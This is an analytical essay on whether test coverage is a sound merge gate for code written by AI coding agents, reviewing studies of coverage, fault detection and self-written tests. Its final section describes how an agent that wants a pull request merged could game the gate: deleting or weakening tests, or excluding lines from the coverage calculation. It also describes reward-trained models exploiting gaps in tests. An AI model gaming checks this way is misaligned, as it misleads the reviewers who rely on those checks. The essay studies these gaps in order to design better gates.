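Coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, while a failure rate is the share of uses in which the program goes wrong. Coverage of 85% doesn't mean that a program works 85% of the time, or that it has a 15% chance of containing a fault. If 2% of refund requests arrive on day 30, the refund function is wrong 2% of the time. If the shop starts sending reminders on the last day and the share rises to 20%, the function is wrong 20% of the time, even though coverage is 100% in both cases.

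Random tests drawn from real use can support a claim about the failure rate. If a program fails with probability θ on each use, the chance that n independent tests reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on θ at 95% confidence:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. If the true failure probability were above the limit, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

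| Random tests, all passed | Upper limit on failure probability (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If 2% of requests arrive on day 30, the chance that 300 randomly drawn requests include none from that day is 0.2%. This calculation doesn't apply to the tests for days 10 and 40, because the programmer picked them by hand. Even two random tests would have ruled out only failure probabilities above 78%.

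Frankl and colleagues distinguish "debug testing", which looks for faults and includes tests guided by coverage, from "operational testing", which imitates real use. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability. Debug testing may find more faults, so they don't conclude that operational testing is always the better choice. But debug testing can also waste effort on failures that hardly ever occur in use.

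The 3/n limit holds only if each test checks the result against the right expected value, so random testing still needs a good oracle. The limit applies only to the version of the program that the team tested, and a team that merges many changes a day can't easily run thousands of fresh tests for each one. Very rare failures require an enormous number of tests, and Hamlet and Taylor consider tests aimed at specific dangers the only way to tackle catastrophic failures.

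The limit also applies only while people use the program in the same way. Weyuker warned that people end up using features nobody expected them to, and she wanted the standard for adequate testing not to depend on expected use. Coverage meets that requirement because a line that runs once a year counts as much as one that runs every second.

### What an uncovered line shows

Low coverage is much stronger evidence than high coverage. If a line is correctly reported as uncovered, no test has run it, so no test could have detected a fault that takes effect only when that line runs. This is true regardless of the tests' inputs, assertions or expected values.

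A refund suite with only the day-40 test reaches 80% line coverage but never runs line 4, which grants the refund. The suite would still pass if that line read `due = False` or deleted the customer's order, so a pass doesn't show that any customer gets a refund.

Weyuker likewise treats an unmet criterion as proof that testing was insufficient, as long as there are tests that could meet it. Unreachable code is the exception, but a reviewer will often want to know about it too, since it may be a mistake or something the author should delete.

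## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Test suites with higher coverage might catch more faults on average, even if coverage can't prove that code is correct. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with tests that people wrote, but several studies from 2026 use tests written by AI models.

### Human-written tests

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs and measured what share of small, deliberately planted faults each suite caught.

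Adding tests to a suite usually raises both its coverage and the number of faults it catches, so the two would rise together even if coverage added no information beyond the number of tests. To control for suite size, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 1,000 suites of each size, from 3 tests to as many as 3,000, and compared suites of the same size.

The study used the correlation coefficient Kendall's τ. For two suites picked at random, τ is the chance that the one with higher coverage catches more faults, minus the chance that it catches fewer. It is 1 if higher coverage always goes with more faults caught, and 0 if the two chances are equal. Without controlling for suite size, τ for statement coverage (nearly the same as line coverage) was between 0.81 and 0.95 in the five programs. At a fixed size, it fell to about zero for Joda Time, a date and time library. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft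 documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured the share of planted faults each suite caught, counting only faults in code the suite ran. For the database HSQLDB, τ between coverage and this share was −0.35, even without fixing suite size. Suites with higher coverage tended to catch a smaller share because they contained tests that ran a lot of code and checked little of it. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but shouldn't be a quality target.

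*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) disputes the method of comparing randomly chosen test suites of the same size. Developers don't decide to write 30 tests and then choose them at random. A suite normally gains coverage by gaining tests, so fixing its size also removes much of the variation in coverage, and the remaining correlation with fault detection is bound to be weaker.

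They also object to studies that record only whether a suite catches one particular fault. With a yes-or-no outcome, the usual correlation coefficient can't get near 1. It reaches at most about 0.8 if half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 if 90% do, so a perfect relationship can look moderate. This objection doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of many planted faults each suite caught.

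Chen and colleagues ran a different experiment on 231 real faults in Java programs. For each fault, they picked developers' tests at random and kept a test only if it ran code that the earlier ones had missed. On average, the resulting suites were more likely to catch the fault than random suites with the same number of tests. The advantage ended when coverage could not rise any further. Suites chosen to catch planted faults kept growing beyond that point and caught more of the real faults.

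So for human-written tests, coverage is a reasonable guide to which test to add next, until coverage reaches its maximum. But a developer had already written a test that caught each fault, so coverage was only needed to help select it, whereas an agent writing new code has to come up with that test itself.

### Tests written from correct code and from faulty code

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this kind of study with tests written by AI models. They took 318 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from Defects4J, a collection of real faults that Chen and colleagues also used. Each method has a faulty version and one with the developers' fix.

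Eleven models from six companies wrote tests for both versions of every method. Two of the models were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 settings. Together they produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. The models received the method and some surrounding code, but no separate description of what the method should do. A suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

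The table gives Pearson's correlation coefficient between coverage and detection. This coefficient also runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. Zhao and colleagues call values below 0.4 weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and 0.7 to 0.9 strong.

| Tests written from | Comparison | Statement coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Suites from all models, mixed | 0.37 | 0.39 |
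| Correct code | Suites from the same model | Typically below 0.2 | Typically below 0.2 |
| Correct code | Model averages | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Correct code | Model averages, 3 tests per suite | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.68 |
| Correct code | Model averages, 5 tests per suite | 0.53 (not significant) | 0.86 |
| Correct code | Model averages, 10 tests per suite | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Faulty code | All three kinds of comparison | Weak | Weak |

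When the tests came from correct code, a model's average branch coverage predicted well how many faults its tests caught. Kendall's τ was 0.76, so the setting with higher branch coverage also caught more faults in about 88% of pairs of settings. The mutation score, which takes far more computing to measure, did no better at 0.86.

Holding the number of tests constant made little difference to the figures for branch coverage. Zhao and colleagues think this is because each model set its own number of tests for each method. Inozemtseva and Holmes, by contrast, had drawn their suites from a pool of tests for the whole program, so a larger suite automatically reached more of it.

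The two studies also differ on whether the type of coverage matters. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that statement coverage, branch coverage and a stricter form were closely correlated, and advised developers to use the simplest. In the tests written by AI models, the three were less closely correlated, and branch coverage predicted fault detection best. This gives teams that can measure both statement and branch coverage a modest reason to set their minimum on branch coverage.

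The figure of 0.86 is weaker support for a coverage floor than it looks. It rests on 13 points, four of which come from two models counted twice. A stronger model may be better both at reaching branches and at checking results, in which case its ability explains both its coverage and its success. The models also didn't have to reach any level of coverage for their tests to count. Under a merge gate they would, and an agent can raise coverage with tests that check very little.

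A merge gate also mostly compares pull requests from the same one or two agents, so the figures for a single model are more relevant to it. These were typically below 0.2, so a model's tests were hardly more likely to catch the fault in methods where they covered more code. However, each model wrote only one suite per version of a method, so this mostly compares different methods and doesn't directly test whether more coverage of the same method would have helped.

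When the tests came from faulty code, the correlation was weak in every comparison, including the one between models. Zhao and colleagues couldn't use the mutation score here because it requires a suite that passes on the existing code, which excludes the tests that reveal the fault.

For example, one of the 318 methods compares two pieces of text and should treat them as equal if they contain the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returns "not equal" for "abc" stored as two different types. A model given the correct version wrote a test that expected "equal" for this input, but when given the faulty version and the same instructions, it wrote one that expected "not equal".

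The refund function from the first section works the same way. Suppose a model writes tests for days 10, 30 and 40 and takes the expected values from the code in front of it:

| Version the model sees | Expected on day 30 | Line and branch coverage | Run on the faulty version | Run on the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (`days <= 30`) | Refund | 100% | Fails | Passes |
| Faulty (`days < 30`) | No refund | 100% | Passes | Fails |

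If the code is correct, the tests' expected values are correct too. A fault introduced later in any branch that the tests run and check will then probably make a test fail, so higher coverage tends to go with more detection. If the code is already faulty, a test can detect the fault only if the model gives it an expected value that differs from what the code produces. Running more of the code gives the model more chances to do this, but the model can just as easily record the wrong behavior as the intended one.

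The study covers only Java and one way of prompting, and the models date from 2025. A newer model might more often detect that the code it is given is wrong. Some of the developers' original tests may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate detection. That can't fully explain the results, since the same models wrote clearly different tests for the two versions of a method.

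### Hard faults in code written by models

The faults in Defects4J are human mistakes. Hamidi and colleagues studied faults in code written by models, using tests also written by a model. Of these studies, theirs most closely resembles the case where a coding agent submits both code and tests.

They used four collections of Python programming tasks, each with a reference solution. Five models wrote ten programs for every task from its original description, and ten more from a version that was deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or otherwise defective. Hamidi and colleagues then used extra tests to look for programs whose results differed from the reference solution, and narrowed these down to the hardest faults:

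| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| Written by the five models | 233,300 |
| Faulty | 73,785 |
| Faults that no more than about a quarter of the tests triggered | 30,513 |
| Hardest fault for each model and task | 6,066 |

Next, a model wrote about ten tests for each of the 6,066 faulty programs, without being given a coverage target. The researchers picked tests at random from these and kept the ones that raised coverage, until the suite matched the coverage of the full set. They repeated this 100 times per fault for statement coverage, branch coverage and the mutation score. Meeting a stricter floor would therefore have required new tests.

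| Suites chosen for | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

These are simple averages over 20 combinations of model and task collection, so the 91 faults from the smallest collection count as much as the 3,925 from the largest. If each fault counts equally, the suites triggered 37%, 44% and 40% of the faults, and still detected less than 2%.

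About 19 out of 20 times that a suite triggered a fault, the program gave a wrong result and the tests still passed. The gap between faults triggered and faults detected was widest for programs written by GPT-5-mini in the largest collection. Suites chosen for branch coverage triggered 81% of the faults in those programs and detected 0.7%.

The study selected hard faults, which lowers the trigger rates. Hamidi and colleagues had already removed 43,272 easier faults, or 59% of the total, because almost any testing would reveal them. About 16% of all the faults gave a wrong result in more than 99% of the tests. The trigger rates therefore don't show that high coverage fails to trigger two thirds of the faults in the code a team's agents write.

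The selection of faults explains less of the gap between triggering and detection. The researchers chose faults that few inputs trigger, but once an input triggers a fault, the test only needs the right expected value to detect it. The selection may still have some effect, since a subtle misreading of the task can lead a model to both a rare fault and a wrong expected value. The defective descriptions may also have contributed, because some didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

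The models and tasks also limit how far the result generalizes. All five models, among them GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small, fast or older, and well behind the best agents of late 2026. The tasks are short and self-contained, whereas an agent in a real repository can look up how other code uses a function, read the documentation and run its tests. Real codebases also have more parts that can interact in unexpected ways. The 1–2% rate is better read as a warning about the method than as an estimate for a current agent.

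In this study, choosing tests by coverage was little better than choosing the same number at random. The short tasks may also explain why this result disagrees with that of Chen and colleagues. Almost any test runs most of the code in a function of a few lines, so coverage soon stops being useful for choosing between tests. But in a large program, a test that reaches new code may be the first to run an entire feature.

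Hamidi and colleagues also tried to improve the expected values by having a model write new assertions for the inputs that triggered faults. The model worked from the task description and did not see the faulty code. For suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5% on average, and to 28.6% in the best case. They report no change for suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, which they attribute to only the assertions having changed. This explanation is hard to follow, because detection depends on the assertions. The improvement supports the view that wrong expected values were a large part of the problem, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

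### Similar coverage, different detection

A comparison of human and model tests seems to point the other way, with the model far ahead. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used 29 real faults from open-source Python projects. Tests by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of them (69.0%), while the developers' existing tests detected 5 (17.2%). Average coverage was similar:

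| | Developers' tests | Model's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 17.2% | 69.0% |
| Line coverage | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Branch coverage | 75.2% | 82.1% |
| Assertions per test | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The model had a large advantage, however. Before it wrote a test, the researchers searched a store of material about the fault, including a description of it and the developers' fix, and gave the model the most relevant parts. The developers had written their tests before anyone knew about the fault, or at least independently of it. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison of ability, and recommend the method for writing a test alongside a fix, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed.

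A merge gate has no such information when a fault first arrives, because nobody has found it yet. But the study shows how much detection can depend on knowing what to look for, even when coverage hardly changes. In one example, the developers tested a function that reads the times in subtitle files with ordinary values such as "10", "3.5" and "7s". The model's test also tried ".5s", which the function couldn't handle.

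The coverage figures are averages over all 52 tasks, but detection was measured only on the 29 with a known fault. Coverage on those 29 alone could differ more. The differences in coverage weren't statistically significant, but with so few tasks that doesn't show they were zero.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write tests for 100 Python classes. A class groups data with the functions that use it. It is harder to test than a single function because the result of one call can depend on earlier calls. Ten model configurations wrote tests for every class with each of four prompts, producing 4,000 suites.

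Line and branch coverage were at or near the maximum for every combination of model and prompt, but the suites caught between 90.2% and 96.2% of the planted faults across the ten configurations. The weakest configuration missed 9.8% of the faults, more than two and a half times the 3.8% missed by the strongest, and this difference was not visible in the coverage figures.

This limits how long the strong correlation that Zhao and colleagues found across models will remain useful, because it depends on some models reaching clearly more branches than others. If most current models reach nearly all branches, at least in code of this size, coverage no longer shows which models write better tests.

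The scores probably overstate how well the tests find faults. Al-Ahmad and colleagues scored only the suites that ran successfully, and the share that did so varied a lot between configurations. They also wrote one of the prompts themselves, instructing the model to produce tests that fail if someone changes an operator, a constant or a condition, which are the kinds of changes made by the tool that planted the faults. That prompt gave the best score in seven of the ten configurations, but it may help less with real faults.

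The human-written suites caught 88.3% of the planted faults on the 82 classes where they ran. Al-Ahmad and colleagues don't treat the difference as evidence that models write better tests, because the human and model suites ran on different sets of classes. The original classes were also correct, so the study can't show whether the same models would have noticed a fault that was already there.

### Later regressions and faults already present

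A test suite can catch regressions, which are faults introduced into working code later, and faults that were already in the code when the tests were written. Most of the disagreement between these studies disappears when the two are considered separately.

The evidence in favor of coverage comes from regressions or experiments that imitate them. Inozemtseva and Holmes planted faults in programs that passed their developers' tests. Chen and colleagues selected from tests whose expected values matched the fixed code. Zhao and colleagues found strong correlations in tests of methods that developers had already repaired. In all three studies, someone had established the correct behavior before the comparison began.

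When the tests came from faulty code, Zhao and colleagues found only a weak relationship between coverage and fault detection. In the study by Hamidi and colleagues, the test suites missed at least 98% of the hard faults at the highest coverage available. The two studies used different languages, kinds of task and sources of faults, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Neither used the strongest current agents, so both would be worth repeating with them.

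A merge gate on new code needs to find faults that are already present. When an agent submits a new function, nobody has established that it works, and the tests often arrive in the same pull request. A coverage floor can ensure that the tests run the new lines, but the evidence linking higher coverage to better fault detection comes mainly from code that was already correct.

The floor still has some value for later edits. If the new function is correct and the tests check its results, those tests will help catch a regression when another agent edits it. A team could reasonably keep a floor for that reason alone, as long as it doesn't treat meeting the floor as evidence that the function works today.

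When a pull request is meant to reorganize old code without changing its behavior, the repository's existing tests act as regression tests. Their expected values have usually survived months or years of use, so if these tests run most of the changed lines and still pass, that is better evidence than the same coverage from tests the agent has just written.

Ordinary diff coverage combines the changed lines run by existing tests with those run only by the agent's own tests. A team could report them separately by running the suite with and without the pull request's test changes, as Dipongkor and colleagues did to measure what agents' tests added. Suppose two pull requests both have 90% diff coverage. Existing tests run 85% of the changed lines in the first, which reorganizes the payment code, but only 5% in the second, which adds a discount feature. The agent's own tests account for the rest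 of the coverage in each. A reviewer with time to check the tests' expected values in only one pull request should choose the discount feature.

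## Tests written by the system that wrote the code

A coding agent's own tests can have wrong expected values even when the agent isn't trying to bypass the merge gate. The agent may misread the requirement and write both the code and the tests to match, or it may base the expected values on whatever the code does. Even when the code is right, the tests may omit behavior the agent didn't think to check, so no test fails if a later change breaks it.

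### Misread, copied and omitted behavior

A shared misreading and copied behavior can produce exactly the same test of the refund function:

```
def test_day_30():
    assert refund_due(30) == False
```

In a shared misreading, the agent takes the refund period to mean fewer than 30 days, an easy mistake if the request only mentions "a 30-day refund period". It writes `days < 30` and, because of the same misreading, a test that expects no refund on day 30. In copied behavior, the agent reads the requirement correctly but types `<` by mistake. It then uses the function's output for day 30 as the test's expected value.

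Either way, the test passes with coverage at 100%. The merge gate will then block a correction to line 3 until someone also changes the test, and an agent that sees only that the test fails may undo the correction. The wrong test is worse here than no day-30 test, because without it the correction would have merged without trouble.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give an example of behavior that tests omitted. An agent built a payment service that uses a key to recognize repeated requests, so that nobody pays twice. The specification tied each key to the user, and the agent's code did this in every run, but none of the agent's tests checked it. When Sion and April planted a fault that tied the key to the login session instead, all the tests still passed.

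A coverage floor gives an agent little reason to fill such gaps, because ordinary tests already run the relevant lines. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) cites earlier work in which about half of the tests that found simulated faults did not raise coverage.

### An illustrative model

How much a passing test is worth depends on how often the code and the tests go wrong together. Suppose the code misreads each requirement with probability m and, when it does, the tests share the misreading with probability s. Suppose also that the tests check every requirement and never fail correct code. Then:

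requirements that are wrong and unflagged = m × s

requirements that are wrong, among those whose tests pass = ms ÷ (1 − m + ms)

The values of m and s in the table are made up for illustration. The last column assumes that misreadings of different requirements are independent.

| Code misreads (m) | Tests share the misreading (s) | Wrong and unflagged | Wrong, if the tests pass | Chance of at least one unflagged error in 20 requirements |
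|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 8.2% | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 15% |

Coverage can be 100% in every row, since a test runs the same lines whatever value it expects. In the top two rows, the code has a 10% chance of getting each requirement wrong before anyone runs a test. Passing tests lower that to 1.1% if they rarely repeat the misreadings in the code, but only to 8.2% if they usually do.

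The bottom row shows the optimistic case for strong models. The tests are as closely tied to the code as in the row above, but the code is wrong so rarely that fewer errors get through than when a weaker model writes the code and the tests are nearly independent.

If the tests also skip one requirement in five, the unflagged share rises from 1% to 2.8% in the top row, but only from 8% to 8.4% in the second, where the tests already missed most misreadings.

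### Tests written after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how much worse a model's tests are when the model has already written faulty code for the same task. The study uses three collections of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974 introductory tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that often need outside libraries). Each task comes with a description, a reference solution and a set of tests.

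Five models wrote ten solutions per task: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output, and dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests because they considered those too easy to catch. If several faulty programs for a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

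The main comparison is modeled on how people use coding assistants. In one condition, the user asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the coding request and the faulty program, presented as the model's answer. In the other, the model wrote tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught 25%. The difference ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

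Konstantinou and colleagues also varied what the model saw and how it was told to work, each time in a new conversation:

| How the model wrote its tests | Average loss in detection, compared with the description alone |
|---|---|
| From the description and the code | 13 points |
| From the code alone | 15 points |
| After first summarizing the code | 16 points |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 13 points |
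| With a second pass to check its own tests | 13 points |

None of the prompting strategies offset the effect of seeing the faulty code. Providing the description with the code gained only about two points over providing the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they could see the code, the models seem to have relied on it and made little use of the description.

A coverage floor would not have distinguished the good test suites from the bad ones, because average line coverage was between 95% and 99% for every model, whether the tests were written after the code or from the description. The number of tests doesn't explain the difference either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests for code it had already written and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults.

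The tests written from the description detected more faults than the others, even though they often triggered fewer. They were no better at finding inputs on which the program goes wrong, so their advantage probably lies in the expected values, which would be the case if models copy behavior from code. This also fits the weak link between coverage and detection that Zhao and colleagues found for tests of faulty code, and the gap between triggering and detection that Hamidi and colleagues found.

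Even when the model saw only the description and not the code, its tests missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those tests must have lacked the right input, and others may have contained the same misreading as the code. The study doesn't include a count of each group.

The 14% and 25% are not estimates for a typical pull request, for the same reasons that Hamidi and colleagues' rates are not. The models also could repair only tests that didn't compile, whereas an agent in a real repository runs its tests and reacts to failures. The agent's results could be better or worse, depending on whether it corrects the code or the expected value.

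Withholding the code from the tester seems to help even when the requirements are vague. In an experiment with deliberately weakened descriptions of the MBPP tasks, tests written from the descriptions alone still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written with the code in view.

### Why separate work fails together

The worry about shared mistakes is much older than coding agents. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed a low-effort way to test programs, which was to run two versions on many inputs and assume the output was right wherever they agreed.

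A test specifies the output that code should produce for a given input, and it passes when the code produces that output. When the same AI system wrote both the code and the test, a pass is good evidence that the code is correct only if the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and every version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

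Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems, for example in handling boundary conditions. Day 30 in the refund function is such a boundary. They limited their conclusion to the one small program they had studied.

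*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five agent tools, written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Each program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several tools.

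Combining programs helped even though they were not fully independent. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, which cut average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

### Are stronger models more independent?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied this on a wider range of tasks. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether the remaining faulty ones failed on the same inputs.

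If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would share about F₁F₂ ÷ T failures by chance. Two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, so sharing all three is 3 standard deviations above that average.

Across all pairs, the overlap in failures averaged 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest value a problem allows. The refund function also goes wrong on edge cases.

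Stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models. The overlap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.8 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.4 for a pair of weaker models. This is partly because weak models share simple errors that strong ones avoid. In one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 solutions that ran too slowly, and none came from the strongest models.

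This is less reassuring for self-written tests than it sounds, because different attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together. Majority voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement possible if failures were independent, compared with 44% when the programs came from different models. Changing the style of prompt made almost no difference. If the same holds for tests, telling a model to "think like a tester" won't make its tests much more independent of the code it has just written.

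Two 2025 papers also provide evidence against the general claim about stronger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same for more capable ones. But the studies on each side measured shared errors differently. Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether two programs failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

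The second measure is arguably more relevant to tests, because a test misses a fault only when the code and the expected value give the same wrong answer. If they are wrong in different ways, the test fails and someone looks into it. Whether stronger models are safer testers of each other's code therefore remains open, and none of these studies measured it for tests directly.

### The case for self-written tests

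A test that can't find a fault in the current code may still catch one introduced later. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls this a hardening test, which takes the current version of the code as its standard and guards against future faults. A hardening test is "strong" if the behavior it records is also correct. The day-10 refund test is strong, but the day-30 test, which expects the wrong result, is at best weak because it might catch a crash on that day but would also fail when someone corrected the code.

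Agents seem to be good at writing hardening tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted faults in code that agents had changed and measured how many each set of tests caught. The tests the agents added caught 68.1%, while the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%. The benchmark's own tests for each task caught more, 77.1%, but the agents' tests caught over a fifth of the faults that the benchmark's tests missed. A team that discarded the agents' tests because they aren't independent would lose a lot of protection.

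Not every agent misreads its requirements. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from detailed specifications, five times each. All 15 programs passed hidden tests that the agent never saw. They found no misreadings that the agent's own tests could have shared with its code, only omissions, which a separate verifier was better at catching. However, they had rewritten one of the specifications after a pilot to make its subtle points explicit, and few real requests are that precise.

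A precise request may matter more than a strong model. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model that wrote the tests never took expected values from the code. With a full specification in plain prose, its tests caught 27 of 30 faults. When it had to plan the tests without the specification, they caught 2. The faults were mostly missing checks on unusual input, which the short requests didn't mention. On algorithmic problems that were already well specified, the extra rules made no difference.

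Current agents still let mistakes through in real codebases. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request built on the agent's earlier work, and hidden tests checked every step, but the agent never saw the results. Agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Models reviewing finished code correctly judged whether it was right only 53% of the time.

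The same agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. That looks like the bottom row of the model, where mistakes are uncommon but the agent's own tests miss most of them. The comparison is loose because Cuadron and Gupta counted every kind of mistake, and some may have been omissions in the code or damage to old features. Even a low rate of mistakes adds up over a long series of changes. A request built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one built on sound code.

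### Telling the cases apart

A team can find out which situation it is in by checking a sample of merged changes. Someone who hasn't read the code works out the right answers from the requirement, including those for boundary values, and compares them with the code's output and the expected values in the agent's tests. Where an expected value is wrong, the team can ask the same model for that value again in several new conversations, giving it only the requirement.

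| Code | Agent's test for that input | Same model, without the code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Expects the same wrong result | Usually gives the right answer | Copied behavior |
| Wrong | Expects the same wrong result | Usually repeats the mistake | Shared misreading |
| Right | None | Not needed | Omitted behavior |
| Right | Expects the right result | Not needed | A useful regression test |

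If most errors in the tests are copied from the code, writing the tests first, or in a separate conversation, should help. If the code and tests misread the requirement in the same way, the team needs a clearer requirement or a different source of expected values. If the code is nearly always right and the tests only leave out cases, the agent's tests are already useful and the team mainly needs more of them.

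Estimating the share of errors that the agent's tests miss requires a large sample of requirements. If the code gets 5% of requirements wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten errors. If the tests miss eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share they miss runs from about 44% to 97%.

An easier way to check whether an agent's tests expect the wrong results is to use the project's history. When someone repairs a fault in code that the agent wrote, the team can record whether the repair also had to change an expected value in one of the agent's tests. If this happens often, the tests have been enforcing faulty behavior. If repairs usually only add a new test, it is more likely that the existing tests didn't cover the faulty behavior. This count leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, so it probably understates how often the tests are wrong.

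The most useful experiment on whether stronger models solve the problem would repeat the comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues with current agents in real repositories. It would include both easy and hard faults, and give each agent a loose and a precise version of every requirement. A model that understood requirements better would write fewer faulty programs, but it might not be a more independent tester, which would detect a larger share of the faults its tests trigger.

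## When the code's author can alter the tests or the settings

A coding agent can usually edit every file in its copy of the repository, including existing tests and often the file that configures the coverage check. To get a pull request through the merge gate, it can improve the code or add good tests, but it can also change what the gate measures.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. High test coverage is some sign of care if programmers wrote the tests to check their work and looked at coverage only afterwards. But if the percentage is their goal, the easiest way to raise it may be to add tests that check hardly anything. An agent may write such tests without being dishonest, simply because it was told to make a check pass.

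*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a Qwen Team paper on training coding agents, gives two reasons why code can pass its tests without doing what people wanted. People rarely write down everything they want, so tests capture only part of it. Training then widens the gap between the tests and what people want, because a model rewarded for passing tests also learns to exploit that gap.

### What each limit detects

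Suppose a pull request deletes the only tests for 200 lines of a 10,000-line codebase with 85% coverage. The number of covered lines falls from 8,500 to 8,300, which lowers overall coverage to 83%. A regression limit of 0.5 percentage points blocks the change, but a minimum for diff coverage doesn't, because the diff contains no executable lines that count toward it.

If the code stays the same and tests stop covering L of its N lines, coverage falls by L ÷ N. The 0.5-point limit therefore allows 50 lines to become untested in this codebase, and 5,000 in a codebase of a million lines.

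Other changes to tests or settings get past both limits:

| Change | Overall coverage | 80% floor on changed lines | 0.5-point regression limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only tests for 200 old lines | 85% → 83% | Passes | Blocks |
| Deletes a test whose lines other tests also run | Stays at 85% | Passes | Passes |
| Weakens or removes an assertion | Stays at 85% | Passes | Passes |
| Excludes 200 untested old lines from the calculation | 85% → 86.7% | Passes | Passes |
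| Adds 100 untested lines in a file that it also excludes | Stays at 85% | Passes | Passes |

Without the exclusion, both limits would block the change in the last row. Diff coverage would be 0%, and overall coverage would fall to 84.2%.

The second and third rows matter because the lost check may be the only one that detects a fault. For example, removing a correct day-30 test of the refund function, or just its assertion, makes a failing test run pass and leaves coverage at 100%.

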